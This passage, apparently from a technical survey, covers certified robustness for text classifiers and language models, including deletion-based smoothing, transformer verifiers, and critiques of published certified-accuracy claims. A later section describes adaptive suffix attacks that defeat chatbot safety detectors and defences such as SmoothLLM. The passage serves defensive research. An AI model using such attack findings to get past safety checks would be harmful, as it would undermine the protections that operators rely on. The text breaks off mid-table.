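The deletion formula, as printed, also requires the correct class to be much more probable than the runner-up. For a 40-word text, it must be at least 40 times as probable for a radius of one word, and at least 780 times as probable for a radius of two.

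For BERT on IMDB with low noise, Zhang and colleagues report certified accuracies of 92.2% for reordering, 90.8% for insertion and 91.4% for deletion, about the same as the 91.5% clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained BERT. The results table gives no radius, so these figures apparently count every correctly classified text that has a certificate, even if its radius is too small to cover a single insertion. Certified accuracy for reordering was still 91.8% when the whole review was shuffled, so word order seems to matter little for judging film reviews.

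#### The comparison with SAFER

For synonyms, the *Text-CRS* radius at low noise is too small to cover a change to every word of an average IMDB review. At high noise, with 250 synonyms per word, the limit on the radius rises from about 89 steps to about 444, which would cover replacing every word of such a review with its second-closest synonym.

Zhang and colleagues claim an average certified accuracy of 81.7% across five attacks, "a 64% improvement over SOTA [state-of-the-art] methods". Only one of the five attacks substitutes synonyms, and on it SAFER averaged 86.5% and *Text-CRS* 88.0%. The other four reorder, insert or delete words, which SAFER doesn't certify against. Counting SAFER's certified accuracy as zero on those four lowers its average to 17.3%, and the claimed 64% is the difference in percentage points between that average and 81.7%. Zhang and colleagues also measured SAFER's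 plain accuracy on those four attacks, which was between 66.8% and 80.0%, or 1.4 to 10.3 points below that of *Text-CRS*.

### Deleting words at random

*CERT-ED* uses one kind of noise for all edits. It deletes each word independently with probability p_del, closes the gaps and classifies the remaining text. Its certificate is stated in edit distance (Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another.

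Random deletions can protect against insertions because they can undo them. If the attacker inserts one word and the noise deletes it, what remains is a random variant of the original text. Substitutions work as they do with masking. If the attacker replaces r words, all r positions are deleted with probability p_del^r, and the original and the altered text then produce the same variants. At most 1 − p_del^r of the probability can shift from the correct class to the runner-up, so the text gets a certificate for r substitutions if

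p_A − p_B > 2(1 − p_del^r)

Substitutions turn out to be the worst case, and the same r covers any mixture of edits. An attacker who may use only one kind of edit is easier to certify against. With p_del = 0.9, p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05, the certificate covers:

| What the attacker may do | Words covered |
|---|---|
| Any edits | 5 |
| Insertions only | 6 |
| Deletions only | 21 |

The last number is so large because the noise already deletes 90% of the words, and a few more make little difference. (The formulas in the paper list insertions and deletions the other way round, since they count the edits that lead from the other text to the certified one.)

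Huang, Marchant and colleagues tested their method on the full test sets of five datasets, with RoBERTa as the base classifier, 4,000 samples per certificate and a failure probability of 5%. They reran RanMASK for comparison. Besides AG News and IMDB, they used one dataset of spam emails and two of unreliable news, arguing that attackers have more reason to target classifiers for these tasks.

| Dataset | Average words | Clean accuracy, RanMASK / CERT-ED | Median certified words, RanMASK / CERT-ED |
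|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 93.9% / 93.3% | 2 / 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 86.9% / 88.3% | 2 / 2 |
| Spam-assassin | 228 | 97.7% / 97.8% | 6 / 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 97.9% / 98.3% | 6 / 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 90.1% / 92.1% | 7 / 8 |

With equal medians, CERT-ED guarantees more than RanMASK, because its two edits can be insertions or deletions as well as substitutions. *CERT-ED* measures this difference by counting the texts that each certificate covers. For a 38-word item and a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, two substitutions give about 10^12 texts, nearly all of them gibberish. On SatNews, CERT-ED's certificates covered up to 10^10 times as many texts as RanMASK's at the same certified accuracy.

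Masking did better than deletion on short texts when the noise was heavy. At a rate of 90% on AG News, RanMASK's median was four words and CERT-ED's was three. Masking, unlike deletion, preserves the text's length and the positions of the remaining words.

CERT-ED's certificates cover insertions, but the attack results don't show an advantage there. Under Clare, an attack that also inserts words, CERT-ED's accuracy on AG News was 67.9% and RanMASK's was 77.3%. RanMASK scored higher partly because it is slower, since the test stopped any attack that reached ten minutes and counted it as failed. CERT-ED runs about three times as fast because its copies are shorter, so the attack on it averaged 8,891 queries, compared with 4,253 for RanMASK.

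### Matching the deletion rate to the length

The formula for r contains the deletion rate but not the length of the text. Even if every variant gets the correct label, p_del^r must be above one half, which limits r to 3 words at a rate of 80%, 6 at 90% and 13 at 95%. The spam and LUN medians of 6 in the table come from a rate of 90%, so the typical text there reached the maximum. A higher rate would raise the limit but leave too little of a short text to classify. At 95%, a 385-word article keeps about 19 words and a 20-word sentence keeps about one.

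*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes the deletion rate depend on the length of the text. This complicates the proof, because an attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the rate. The original and the altered text can still produce the same variant, but their probabilities of producing it are no longer proportional.

As an exaggerated example, suppose the deletion rate is 50% for a ten-word text and 60% for an eleven-word text, and the attacker inserts one word. The probability of a variant that keeps two particular original words rises from 0.00098 to 0.00161, while that of a variant that keeps eight particular words falls from 0.00098 to 0.00014. The proof must cover the worst case, in which the base classifier is right mainly on the long variants that the insertion has made rare.

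Finding the worst such classifier is a knapsack problem, in which one fills a container with items of different weights and values. Here the proof makes up the known share of correct answers from the variants that contribute least after the attack. Because the rate depends only on length, the bound depends only on the lengths of the two texts and the number of words they share in the same order. For five edits, the certifier therefore checks 21 combinations of insertions, deletions and substitutions instead of a vast number of texts.

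A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts texts into groups and tunes the rate for each group on data. Across four language tasks, *AdaptDel* reports median certificates that cover up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts than the best earlier ones, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. In the CERT-ED results for SatNews, eight edits correspond to about 10^55 texts, or nearly seven orders of magnitude per edit. For texts of that length, a gain of 30 orders would amount to only four or five more edited words.

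### A Levenshtein certificate without sampling

All of these methods need thousands of runs of the base classifier for each certificate. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, avoid this with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much one edit to the input can change the network's output. If one edit can change the margin by at most 1 and the margin is 2.3, no two edits can reverse the prediction. One run of the network gives the margin, and the certificate has no failure probability.

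The calculation requires such a constant for every layer. The paper derives these constants only for convolutional networks, which it trains to keep the overall constant at 1, so the method does not cover BERT or RoBERTa. On AG News, it certified 38.80% of examples against one single-character edit and 13.93% against two, and ran about four orders of magnitude faster than earlier verifiers. These certificates cover far less than CERT-ED's, which hold for changes to two whole words on over half of AG News items.

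### Every word or any word

Certificates based on a word budget and those based on a synonym list protect against different attackers, and neither kind implies the other. Jia and colleagues' certificates hold even if an attacker replaces every word of a film review with a listed synonym, and the median certificate covers about 10^31 texts. CERT-ED's median certificate on IMDB covers about 10^14 texts, including ones with typing errors, invented words and added negations, which Jia and colleagues' certificates don't cover. But it allows at most two edits, whereas Alzantot and colleagues' successful attacks changed about one word in seven, or 34 in a review of average length.

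Dropping the list also allows many more replacements that change the correct label. One edit turns "a moving film" into "a boring film", and a classifier certified for one edit on the first text must give both the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. A better proof can't change this, which limits how large an edit budget is worth certifying. *CERT-ED* acknowledges that the sentiment of a text can depend on one adjective, whereas signs of unreliable news tend to appear throughout an article. The median certificates fit this explanation. IMDB reviews and the spam dataset's emails have almost the same average length, but with 90% of the words deleted at random, the median certificate covered two edits for the reviews and six for the emails.

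## Certifying Transformers and large language models

Jia and colleagues' interval method works well on a shallow CNN but gives no usable bounds on BERT, and most of the sampling methods for text were tested on models no larger than BERT and RoBERTa. Both approaches extend to larger models, but deterministic bounds have to pass through a transformer's attention layers without becoming too wide, and sampling needs thousands of model runs, each of which may take a second or more.

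### Why attention loosens interval bounds

An attention layer applies three linear maps to each word's current vector to compute a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one word's query with another word's key gives a score. Softmax turns each word's scores into weights that sum to 1, and the layer's output for that word is the weighted average of all the values.

If an attacker can change a word, its query, key and value all become uncertain. The layer then multiplies uncertain queries by uncertain keys, and uncertain attention weights by uncertain values. Interval rules exist for both steps, but they treat every factor as if it could vary independently. In a network that splits 512 coordinates among eight attention heads (parallel copies of this calculation), each score is a sum of 64 products, and its interval is computed as if all 64 could reach their worst values at once. The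 changed word also affects the attention weights of all the other words, so every position is uncertain after one layer.

### Planes instead of boxes

In 2020, Shi and colleagues published a transformer verifier based on linear relaxation. It bounds each activation above and below with linear functions instead of constants, which preserves some information about how activations depend on each other.

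Let q lie between q_L and q_U, and k between k_L and k_U. As Liu and colleagues present them, Shi and colleagues' bounds on the product are

k_L·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_L ≤ q·k ≤ k_U·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_U

Each bound is a plane that equals the true product at three corners of the rectangle of possible values. Its largest error, (q_U − q_L)(k_U − k_L), is at the fourth corner, so halving both ranges cuts that error to a quarter.

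Suppose q lies between −1 and 2, k lies between 3 and 4, and the network computes qk − 4q. With intervals, qk and 4q each lie between −4 and 8, so their difference could be anything from −12 to 12. The upper plane for qk is 4q − k + 4. Subtracting 4q leaves 4 − k, which is at most 1. The lower plane is 3q − k + 3, which leaves 3 − q − k, and this is at least −3. The planes therefore bound the difference between −3 and 1, which is close to the true range of −2 to 1 and much tighter than the interval bounds.

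To bound softmax, the verifier bounds the exponential and the reciprocal of the sum with straight lines, and treats their product like any other product. It then substitutes each linear function into the next until it has a lower bound on the margin of the form w·x + b, where x is the original input. If one word's vector can move by a distance of up to ε, the margin can't fall below w·x + b − ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the norm of the weights on that word, dual to the norm used to measure the distance.

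DeepT (Bonaert et al., 2021) uses zonotopes instead. A zonotope describes each activation as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns e₁, e₂ and so on, each between −1 and 1. Two activations that are always equal might both be 0.5 + 0.5e₁, so their difference is exactly 0. A product of two such expressions contains terms like e₁·e₂, which the verifier has to enclose with a new unknown, so it still loses some precision on attention. DeepT's "multi-norm" zonotopes can also limit several unknowns jointly, so they can describe a ball around a word vector without first enclosing it in a box.

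### Choosing between planes

A second pair of planes also bounds the product, each loose at a different corner. In the example, the other lower plane is 4q + 2k − 8. Subtracting 4q leaves 2k − 8, whose minimum is −2, the exact answer. BuFFeT, a verifier published by Liu and colleagues in May 2026, is designed to use whichever plane is better.

Taking the smaller of two upper planes, U₁ and U₂, would give the tightest bound, but the minimum of two planes has a crease and is no longer linear. Keeping track of the pieces through many products would take exponential time. Liu and colleagues rewrite the minimum as U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂) and replace the ReLU with a straight line of slope α below it. The result is a weighted average of the planes:

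(1 − α)·U₁ + α·U₂, with α between 0 and 1

An average of two upper bounds is still an upper bound, so every choice of α is sound. Setting α = 0 gives Shi and colleagues' plane. One version of BuFFeT uses a rule to set each α to 0 or 1. The other adjusts all of them by gradient steps and stops once the lower bound on the margin is positive.

The printed rule is flawed because it compares how far U₁ − U₂ can rise above zero with how far it can fall below, and these two distances are always equal when computed from the ranges of q and k with the printed formulas. In the example, both are 3. But the rule-based version produced different results from the baseline, so the code presumably computes the ranges another way.

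Liu and colleagues tested transformers with one, two, three and six layers and 512 coordinates per word, and TinyBERT, a compressed BERT with four layers instead of the standard twelve. They trained each model on SST and on Yelp reviews, then ran 1,400 verification tasks, 140 for each of the ten trained models. In each task, the vector of one word could move within an L1 radius (a limit on the sum of the absolute changes to its coordinates), and the verifier searched for the largest radius it could certify.

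With one layer, BuFFeT did about as well as the baseline. With six, the optimised version certified radii up to 3.6 times as large, and the rule-based version up to 1.8 times. The gain is expensive:

| Average time per task on SST | Shi and colleagues | BuFFeT, rule | BuFFeT, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 102 s |
| 6 layers | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s |
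| TinyBERT | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |

In a smaller test on the three-layer SST model at a fixed radius, optimising the planes raised the lower bound on the margin by only 0.46% on average. Wei and colleagues' tighter softmax bound raised it by 1.18%, so products are not the only source of looseness. Using both raised it by 1.61%.

Liu and colleagues report radii, not certified accuracy, which would be the share of sentences certified against a list of synonyms. To cover actual words, they suggest combining their verifier with boxes drawn around those words. Even then, a certificate for one changed word in a six-layer model would be much weaker than Jia and colleagues' certificates, which allow every word of a review to change.

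### What sampling costs

A smoothing certificate depends on the random variants of a text and the model's answers to them, so the number of layers doesn't matter. It also works for models that outsiders can use only through an API, but it requires many calls. *CluCERT* uses 1,000 variants per text and tests 2,000 texts per dataset. At one second per call, run one after another, the calls would take about 17 minutes for each text and 23 days for each dataset.

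The masked variants are also hard for a model to classify if it wasn't trained on them. Zeng and colleagues trained their classifier on masked text, but a user of a commercial language model usually can't retrain it. The model then has to classify texts with most of their words missing, which were rare in its training data. It makes more mistakes, so the correct class gets a smaller share of the votes and the certified budget shrinks.

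In 2024, Ji and colleagues proposed self-denoised smoothing as a remedy. The language model first fills the gaps in each masked copy and then classifies the completed text. The masking certificate still holds because the model fills the gaps without seeing the hidden words. If the attacker's changes are all hidden, the original and altered texts produce the same masked copy, so the model has the same chance of giving each answer. Filling and classifying together count as the base classifier.

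In *CluCERT*'s tests with Vicuna, an open language model, replacing plain masking with self-denoising raised accuracy on unaltered text from 84.2% to 90.4% on SST-2 and from 82.3% to 84.1% on AG News. But self-denoising needs an additional model call for every variant, in which the model writes text instead of a single label, and nothing checks that the new words fit the original meaning.

### CluCERT's clusters and recovery factor

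CluCERT replaces the model's guesses with synonyms and then discards variants that seem to have drifted in meaning:

1. A language model ranks the words by importance, and the procedure keeps a fixed number of them.
2. The procedure hides random words of this shortened text and replaces them with synonyms from WordNet, neighbours in a vector space or specialised word lists.
3. BERT turns each variant into a vector. A clustering algorithm groups similar vectors, and only the largest group remains.
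4. The language model classifies the remaining variants and the majority wins.

The text gets a certificate for d changed words if

p_A − p_B > 2γΔ

Here Δ is the probability that at least one changed word stays visible, as in the masking bound, and p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the leading class and the runner-up. The recovery factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, is new. It is meant to account for the model often giving the same answer even when a changed word is visible.

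*CluCERT* defines γ as the largest probability, over all pairs of texts and all choices of visible words, that the two recovered texts get different labels. The proof assumes that recovery is deterministic. If the classifier is deterministic too, each of these probabilities is either 0 or 1, so a single pair with different labels makes γ equal to 1. For practically any real classifier, the recovery factor therefore gives no benefit. The experiments nevertheless replace this factor with the estimated p_A, assuming that the model's answer is independent of whether a changed word is visible. Zeng and colleagues used the same shortcut, which can produce false certificates.

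The synonym step creates a further gap in the proof, which requires the recovered texts to be identical whenever all the changed words are hidden. Self-denoising meets this requirement, but CluCERT draws each replacement from the synonyms of the hidden word. If the attacker changes "dull" to "brilliant" and the procedure hides that position, the replacement might be "dreary" in the original text and "superb" in the altered one, so the recovered texts would differ even though the changed word was hidden.

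Shortening the text also causes a problem. The certificate counts changes to the words kept in step 1, but a change to the full text could alter the ranking and therefore which words are kept.

*CluCERT* proves that its clustering enlarges the certified radius if it raises the probability of the correct class and lowers that of every other class. The theorem assumes these changes and doesn't show that clustering produces them. A small improvement in the probabilities may not enlarge the radius, because the radius is a whole number and the proof rounds the increase down, possibly to zero.

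Discarding samples also undermines the statistical guarantee. Suppose 700 of 1,000 variants get the correct label, and the largest cluster has 600 variants, of which 570 are correct. The procedure keeps only the largest cluster, so it uses an accuracy of 95% instead of 70%, but the masking bound applies to the accuracy over all the variants. The proof also doesn't cover the possibility that an attacker's change could make a different cluster the largest.

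With ChatGPT-3.5 as the base model, *CluCERT* reports these average certified radii, in words:

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Clustering accounts for 18% to 31% of the gain over RanMASK. The radii can't be taken literally, as the GSM8K results in the last column show. GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems, and *CluCERT* defines a radius of one as covering the replacement of any one word by any other. A model with a radius of one would therefore give the same answer if "three apples" were changed to "five apples".

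The attack results don't depend on the theorem. TextBugger, an attack that makes small changes to words, had a success rate on SST-2 of 41.3% against CluCERT, 44.6% against self-denoising and 52.3% against plain masking. CluCERT also generated its variants about 6.8 times as fast as self-denoising, because finding a synonym doesn't require a language model. CluCERT looks like a modest improvement as an empirical defence, but its certificates are estimates.

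### Certifying a safety decision

Certifying a chatbot requires deciding what should stay constant, because its answer is not a class label. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies a safety detector, a language model instructed to judge whether a request is harmful. The certificate guarantees that the smoothed detector still flags a harmful request after a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words) have changed, but it doesn't cover what the chatbot would write.

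The smoothed detector's score is the share of random variants that the base detector flags. The variants come from masking each token with probability β, or from replacing it with a random token from the vocabulary. With masking, all d changed tokens are hidden with probability β^d, so the score after an attack is at least

p_A − (1 − β^d)

where p_A is the score of the original request. For a given p_A, random replacement gives a certificate at least as good, because the original and the altered text can both produce any variant. The advantage shrinks as the vocabulary grows.

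Chen and colleagues tested 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful prompts, with a million samples per request and a failure probability of 1%. With β = 0.1, they obtained these average numbers of certified token changes anywhere in the request:

| Language model used as detector | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
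| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

These figures depend on a very low threshold. The detector flags any request that scores at least 0.000046, whereas a majority vote would require 0.5. With β = 0.1 and two changed tokens, 99% of the masked variants contain at least one of them. Even if the base detector flagged every variant of the original, the guaranteed score would be 0.01, which is above 0.000046 but far below 0.5. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.1, the average certified radius fell to zero for both kinds of noise.

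A low threshold makes sense for a detector if harmless requests almost never trigger it. Chen and colleagues chose theirs by testing harmless prompts, but they note that this is not an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate. In the worst case that the certificate allows, the score is 0.000046, so about one variant in 22,000 gets flagged, and the detector would need about 100,000 samples to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one flag. The actual score after an attack may be much higher, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that.

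For such short requests, a radius of two is close to the largest that would be useful. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens one can change before a request might lose its harmful meaning, and the average was 2.12. A detector certified well beyond that would have to flag harmless text. To test longer text, they repeated each request five times, which raised the estimate to 14.60. The certified radius for Llama-3-8B with random replacement and β = 0.25 rose only to 6.62. With masking at the same β, the formula limits the radius to seven for text of any length, because 0.25^8 is below the threshold.

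### Appended text and attack results

Many attacks on chatbots append text to an unchanged request. For this case, Chen and colleagues keep the first ten tokens fixed, add padding after the request and apply the noise to everything after those ten tokens. With β = 0.25, the average certificate for Llama-3-8B covered 6.57 token changes with masking and 6.41 with random replacement. The certificate applies to substitutions within the padded region, so it doesn't cover an added string of arbitrary length.

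Raising β to 1 makes the radius infinite, because the detector's input is then only the first ten tokens. Appended text cannot affect its output, even text that turns the request into a different one.

The attacks in the same paper append 20 tokens, about three times what the certificates cover. Unlike the certificates, the paper's attack tests measure whether the protected chatbot refuses, judged by a list of typical refusal phrases. Four defences without randomness had often scored above 90% against attackers who didn't know about them. Against an attacker who could optimise against the whole system, they scored 0% in eleven of twelve combinations of defence and model, and 2% in the other. Defences that randomly masked or replaced tokens still scored between 80% and 88%.

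Chen and colleagues don't take the high scores as evidence of robustness. They would expect a detector to fail often, because twenty tokens are enough to change what a request means. They suspect that randomness mainly hinders the attacker's search. The true robustness against such attacks is therefore unknown, and the certificates can't establish it because they concern the detector and a smaller number of changes.

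### Guarantees that depend on an assumption

Chen and colleagues' certificates hold for any base detector and any attacker within the stated limit, apart from the sampling's failure probability. Other guarantees for language models require an assumption about how attacks behave.

In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) presents SmoothLLM, a defence that makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and takes a majority vote over the chatbot's responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack string stops working once at least k of its characters have changed. Given k, the probability that the defence succeeds can be calculated with combinatorics.

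Suppose an attack string has 100 characters, each changes independently with probability 10%, and the attack fails when at least k of them change. If k is 5, the attack fails on 97.6% of the copies, and with ten copies the chance that it succeeds on more than half is below one in ten million. If k is 20, the attack fails on only 0.2% of the copies, and the defence gives almost no protection. The result therefore depends on k, which the user doesn't know. k may be small for strings that earlier attacks produced, but an attacker who knows about the defence can look for strings that tolerate more changes.

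Making an assumption about the attack can greatly increase the number of characters a certificate covers. When Chen and colleagues applied random character changes to their detectors and assumed nothing about the attack, the average certificate covered between 2.25 and 3.84 characters anywhere in the request. SmoothLLM's guarantee can cover a string of 100 characters because its assumption excludes the strings that would defeat it. The published guarantees for RanMASK and CluCERT are also conditional, since each replaces an unknown worst case with an average.

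### Text and images together

Some models classify text and images together, and an attacker may change both. Certifying a model against changes to each one separately doesn't certify it against changes to both at once. Suppose a detector's score is 0.9, the threshold is 0.5, and changes to either the text or the image alone can lower the score by up to 0.3. Neither attack succeeds alone, but together they could lower the score to 0.3, which is below the threshold.

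In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive a joint certificate for images and text. They add Gaussian noise to the image and random tokens to the text. As in Cohen and colleagues' proof, they then rank all pairs of noisy image and noisy text by how much more likely each pair is after the attack than before. The Gaussian noise makes the ranking continuous, so computing the certificate only requires solving an equation for a single cut-off.

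Delattre and colleagues tested their joint certificate on memes whose text and image are harmless separately but harmful together. With up to three token changes in appended text and an image radius of 0.5, they certified 38% of the examples. The average certified image radius was 3.76 when the attacker could also change one token, compared with 3.99 for a certificate that covers only the image. Both averages use the same threshold of 0.000046 and come from 100 of the 400 memes, chosen because at least one method could certify them. When the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text, the joint certificate covered 0.33 tokens on average. Certifying one meme took about 500 seconds on an H100, a processor built for AI. Nearly all of that time was spent running the model on 10,000 noisy variants, and Delattre and colleagues attribute less than one second to calculating the certificate.

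## Checking and comparing published certified accuracies

Published certified accuracies differ in the attacker they assume, the examples they count and the strength of the proof behind them. Anyone who wants to use such a figure can check it in this order:

1. Identify the attack set: the permitted replacements, any filter on them and the number of words that may change. Without a defined attack set, a figure can't be a certified accuracy.
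2. Find the denominator. Certified accuracy counts every test example, including those the model misclassifies. Dividing by the correctly classified examples alone gives a higher number.
3. Look up the size of the test sample and how the researchers drew it. The percentage times the sample size should be close to a whole number. On Ye and colleagues' 6,500 Amazon reviews, a baseline's 12.36% would be 803.4 reviews, and neither 803 nor 804 rounds to 12.36%.
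4. Establish whether the guarantee is deterministic, as with interval bounds, or statistical, as with random sampling.
5. For a statistical guarantee, find the failure probability and whether it applies to each example or to the whole test set.
6. Check how abstentions count. Suppose that a procedure certifies 600 of 1,000 texts correctly and 100 incorrectly, and abstains on 300. Its certified accuracy is 60%, but leaving out the abstentions would give 86%.
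7. Find the clean accuracy of the model that has the certificates. For a smoothed classifier, this is the accuracy of the vote over random variants, which can be lower than the base classifier's accuracy.
8. Check that the procedure bounds every quantity it estimates. RanMASK fails here because it replaces the unknown β with an average.

Certified accuracies measured against different attack sets can still be compared if one set contains the other. If the accuracy against the larger set is higher, it is the stronger result.

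### Two figures for one baseline

Jia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 74.2% for their CNN on IMDB, while Ye and colleagues give 79.74% for the same method. Both figures can be correct, because three things changed between the two tests:

- The substitution sets. Jia and colleagues allow up to eight neighbours per word and filter them with a language model. Ye and colleagues allow every word with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 and describe no filter.
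- The test reviews. Jia and colleagues drew 1,000 reviews at random and Ye and colleagues 1,250. Two such samples from the 25,000 test reviews would have only about 50 reviews in common.
- The trained model. Ye and colleagues retrained the baseline for 60 epochs. They describe it as a standard text CNN, which keeps the largest output of each filter, whereas Jia and colleagues' CNN averages the outputs over the review. They also don't mention deleting out-of-vocabulary words, as Jia and colleagues did.

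The choice of test reviews probably explains little of the 5.5-point gap. For two independent samples of these sizes, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance deviation) is about 1.8 points. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the substitution sets or the model, but how much comes from each can't be determined from these two figures.

It isn't clear which substitution sets are larger. For vectors of length one, a Euclidean distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.875, so the 0.8 threshold used by Ye and colleagues looks more permissive. But they first removed the components that all word vectors share, which tends to lower similarities, so fewer words pass any given threshold.

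The 79.74% therefore doesn't show that anyone improved on Jia and colleagues' method. SAFER's 81.16% should be compared with this figure, because Ye and colleagues retrained and tested that baseline themselves. The lead is then 1.42 points, rather than the seven points obtained by subtracting 74.2%. Other researchers also tested CNNs trained with interval bounds on IMDB. Zhao and colleagues got 68.60% without the language-model filter, and Wang and colleagues got 76.73% with a slightly larger network. Results for roughly the same method on the same dataset thus span 11 points.

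Results for SAFER vary far more. Ye and colleagues conclude from their certified accuracy of 87.35% with BERT that accuracy under the TextFooler attack must be at least as high. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, list SAFER with BERT at 9.5% under TextFooler on the same dataset. Ye and colleagues' conclusion holds only if TextFooler is restricted to SAFER's synonym table. With its default settings, which Bouri and Saoud used for their BERT tests, TextFooler can substitute words that aren't in the table.

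### False certificates across a test set

Ye and colleagues allow a 1% failure probability for each review, so a test on 1,250 reviews could produce up to 12.5 false certificates on average, or one percentage point of certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues allow 0.1% for each of 500 images, which could produce up to 0.5 false certificates on average, or 0.1 percentage points.

The actual numbers of false certificates are probably much lower, because only examples that fail the condition for a certificate can get a false one. For SAFER's CNN, which left about 235 reviews without a certificate, the expected number of false certificates is at most about 2.4. A false certificate doesn't mean an attack exists, because the condition is stricter than robustness requires.

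In the worst case, a failure probability of 1% for each example makes at least one false certificate almost certain in a set of 1,250 reviews. With a failure probability of 0.1% and 500 examples, the chance of at least one is up to 39%.

Researchers can fix this without additional runs of the model by dividing the 1% by the number of reviews. The failure probability for each review is then 0.000008, and the chance of any false certificate in the sample is at most 1%. For SAFER with two classes and 5,000 random variants, this would increase the allowance for sampling error from 0.046 to 0.071, so the correct class would need a somewhat larger lead.

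For results that already use 1% per review, a reader can instead subtract an allowance for false certificates. If the random draws for different reviews are independent, there is a 99% chance of at most 21 false certificates among 1,250 reviews, even in the worst case. Subtracting all 21 would lower SAFER's 81.16% to about 79.5%.

False certificates can only inflate the certified accuracy, and testing more reviews doesn't reduce their expected share. An unrepresentative sample of reviews is a separate source of error. It can shift the certified accuracy in either direction, but the shift tends to shrink as the sample grows.

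### Comparing two models on the same reviews

SAFER's 1.42-point lead is the difference between two certified accuracies, each with a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the two accuracies came from separate samples of reviews, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.1² + 1.1²), or about 1.6 points, which is larger than the lead.

But Ye and colleagues presumably tested both models on the same reviews, which makes this calculation inappropriate. Reviews that are easy to certify with both models, or hard with both, don't help determine which model is better, and their number in the sample affects both results equally.

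A paired comparison uses only the reviews on which the models differ. Let b be the number of reviews that only SAFER certifies and c the number that only the baseline certifies. The lead is b − c reviews, and if the models were equally good, its standard error would be about √(b + c). SAFER's lead is about 18 reviews, which is compatible with very different values of b and c:

| Certified only by SAFER (b) | Certified only by the baseline (c) | Standard error, in reviews | Lead divided by standard error |
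|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 34 | 16 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| 109 | 91 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 253 | 235 | 22.1 | 0.8 |

A ratio above about 2 usually counts as evidence of a real difference. The first row would be overwhelming evidence for SAFER's model, while the last row, in which every review gets a certificate from at least one model, would be almost no evidence. Ye and colleagues don't report b and c, so their results can't show whether the difference is real.

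Even a convincing paired result would apply only to the two trained networks. Retraining either one from a different random starting point would give a different network, so comparing training methods requires several runs of each.

### Growth bounds: certified in name

Bouri and Saoud propose a training method based on a growth bound matrix (GBM). Each entry M_ij is an upper limit on how steeply output i can rise or fall when input coordinate j changes, wherever the input lies. If a substitution changes the coordinates by amounts δ_j, output i changes by at most

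Σ M_ij |δ_j|

Suppose an output depends on two coordinates with limits of 0.5 and 2, and a substitution changes the coordinates by 0.4 and 0.1. The output can then change by at most 0.5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. Training adds the sum of all entries of M to the loss, which makes the model less sensitive to its input. Training a bidirectional LSTM on IMDB with this method took 25 seconds per epoch, compared with almost five minutes for interval-bound training.

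Bouri and colleagues extended the method in 2026. S-GBT also limits the second derivatives, which describe how quickly the slopes themselves change. With T_ijk as the limit for output i and coordinates j and k, the new bound on the change is

Σ M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|

The S-GBT paper claims stronger guarantees than GBM provides, but its bound can't be tighter for the same network because it equals the GBM bound plus a term that is never negative. Consider the function x² for x between −2 and 2. Its slope is at most 4 in size, and its second derivative is always 2. Moving from x = 0 to x = 1 changes the output by 1, but the GBM bound allows a change of 4 and the S-GBT bound a change of 5. Second derivatives would help if the formula used the slope at x = 0, which is zero, instead of the largest slope on the interval. The bound would then be exactly 1.

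Penalising second derivatives during training might still make a model more robust. But certifying a text requires bounding how much the class scores can change under the largest permitted substitutions at every position, then comparing that bound with the text's margin. The published formulas do not give this bound. For LSTMs, both papers compute the limits only for the last step in each reading direction, and for CNNs the formulas end at the pooling layer, before the class scores.

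Both papers report clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, not certified accuracy in the usual sense. Bouri and Saoud's "84.3% certified robust accuracy" on IMDB is an LSTM's accuracy under PSO, an attack that takes its replacement words from HowNet, a database of word meanings. The same model's accuracy was 77.8% under the genetic attack and 76.8% under PWWS, so the 84.3% comes from the least successful of the three attacks.

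#### A change of denominator

S-GBT's reported gains of up to 23.4 points over GBM are also hard to interpret because the two methods may have been tested on differently selected examples. For S-GBT, Bouri and colleagues count only examples that the model already classifies correctly. For GBM, they repeat the results from the earlier paper by Bouri and Saoud, who attacked 1,000 random test examples and don't mention any such selection.

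The earlier results appear to be percentages of all examples. For instance, the CNN trained with interval bounds had 76.0% accuracy under the genetic attack on IMDB, close to the 75.0% that Jia and colleagues measured on all their test reviews. Counting only correctly classified reviews would have given roughly 93%. But S-GBT's accuracy under attack is higher than its clean accuracy in most cases, which shows that the two have different denominators.

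Multiplying S-GBT's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy gives an estimate of its share of all examples. Under PSO, the results are:

| Dataset and model | GBM | S-GBT, as published | S-GBT, share of all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
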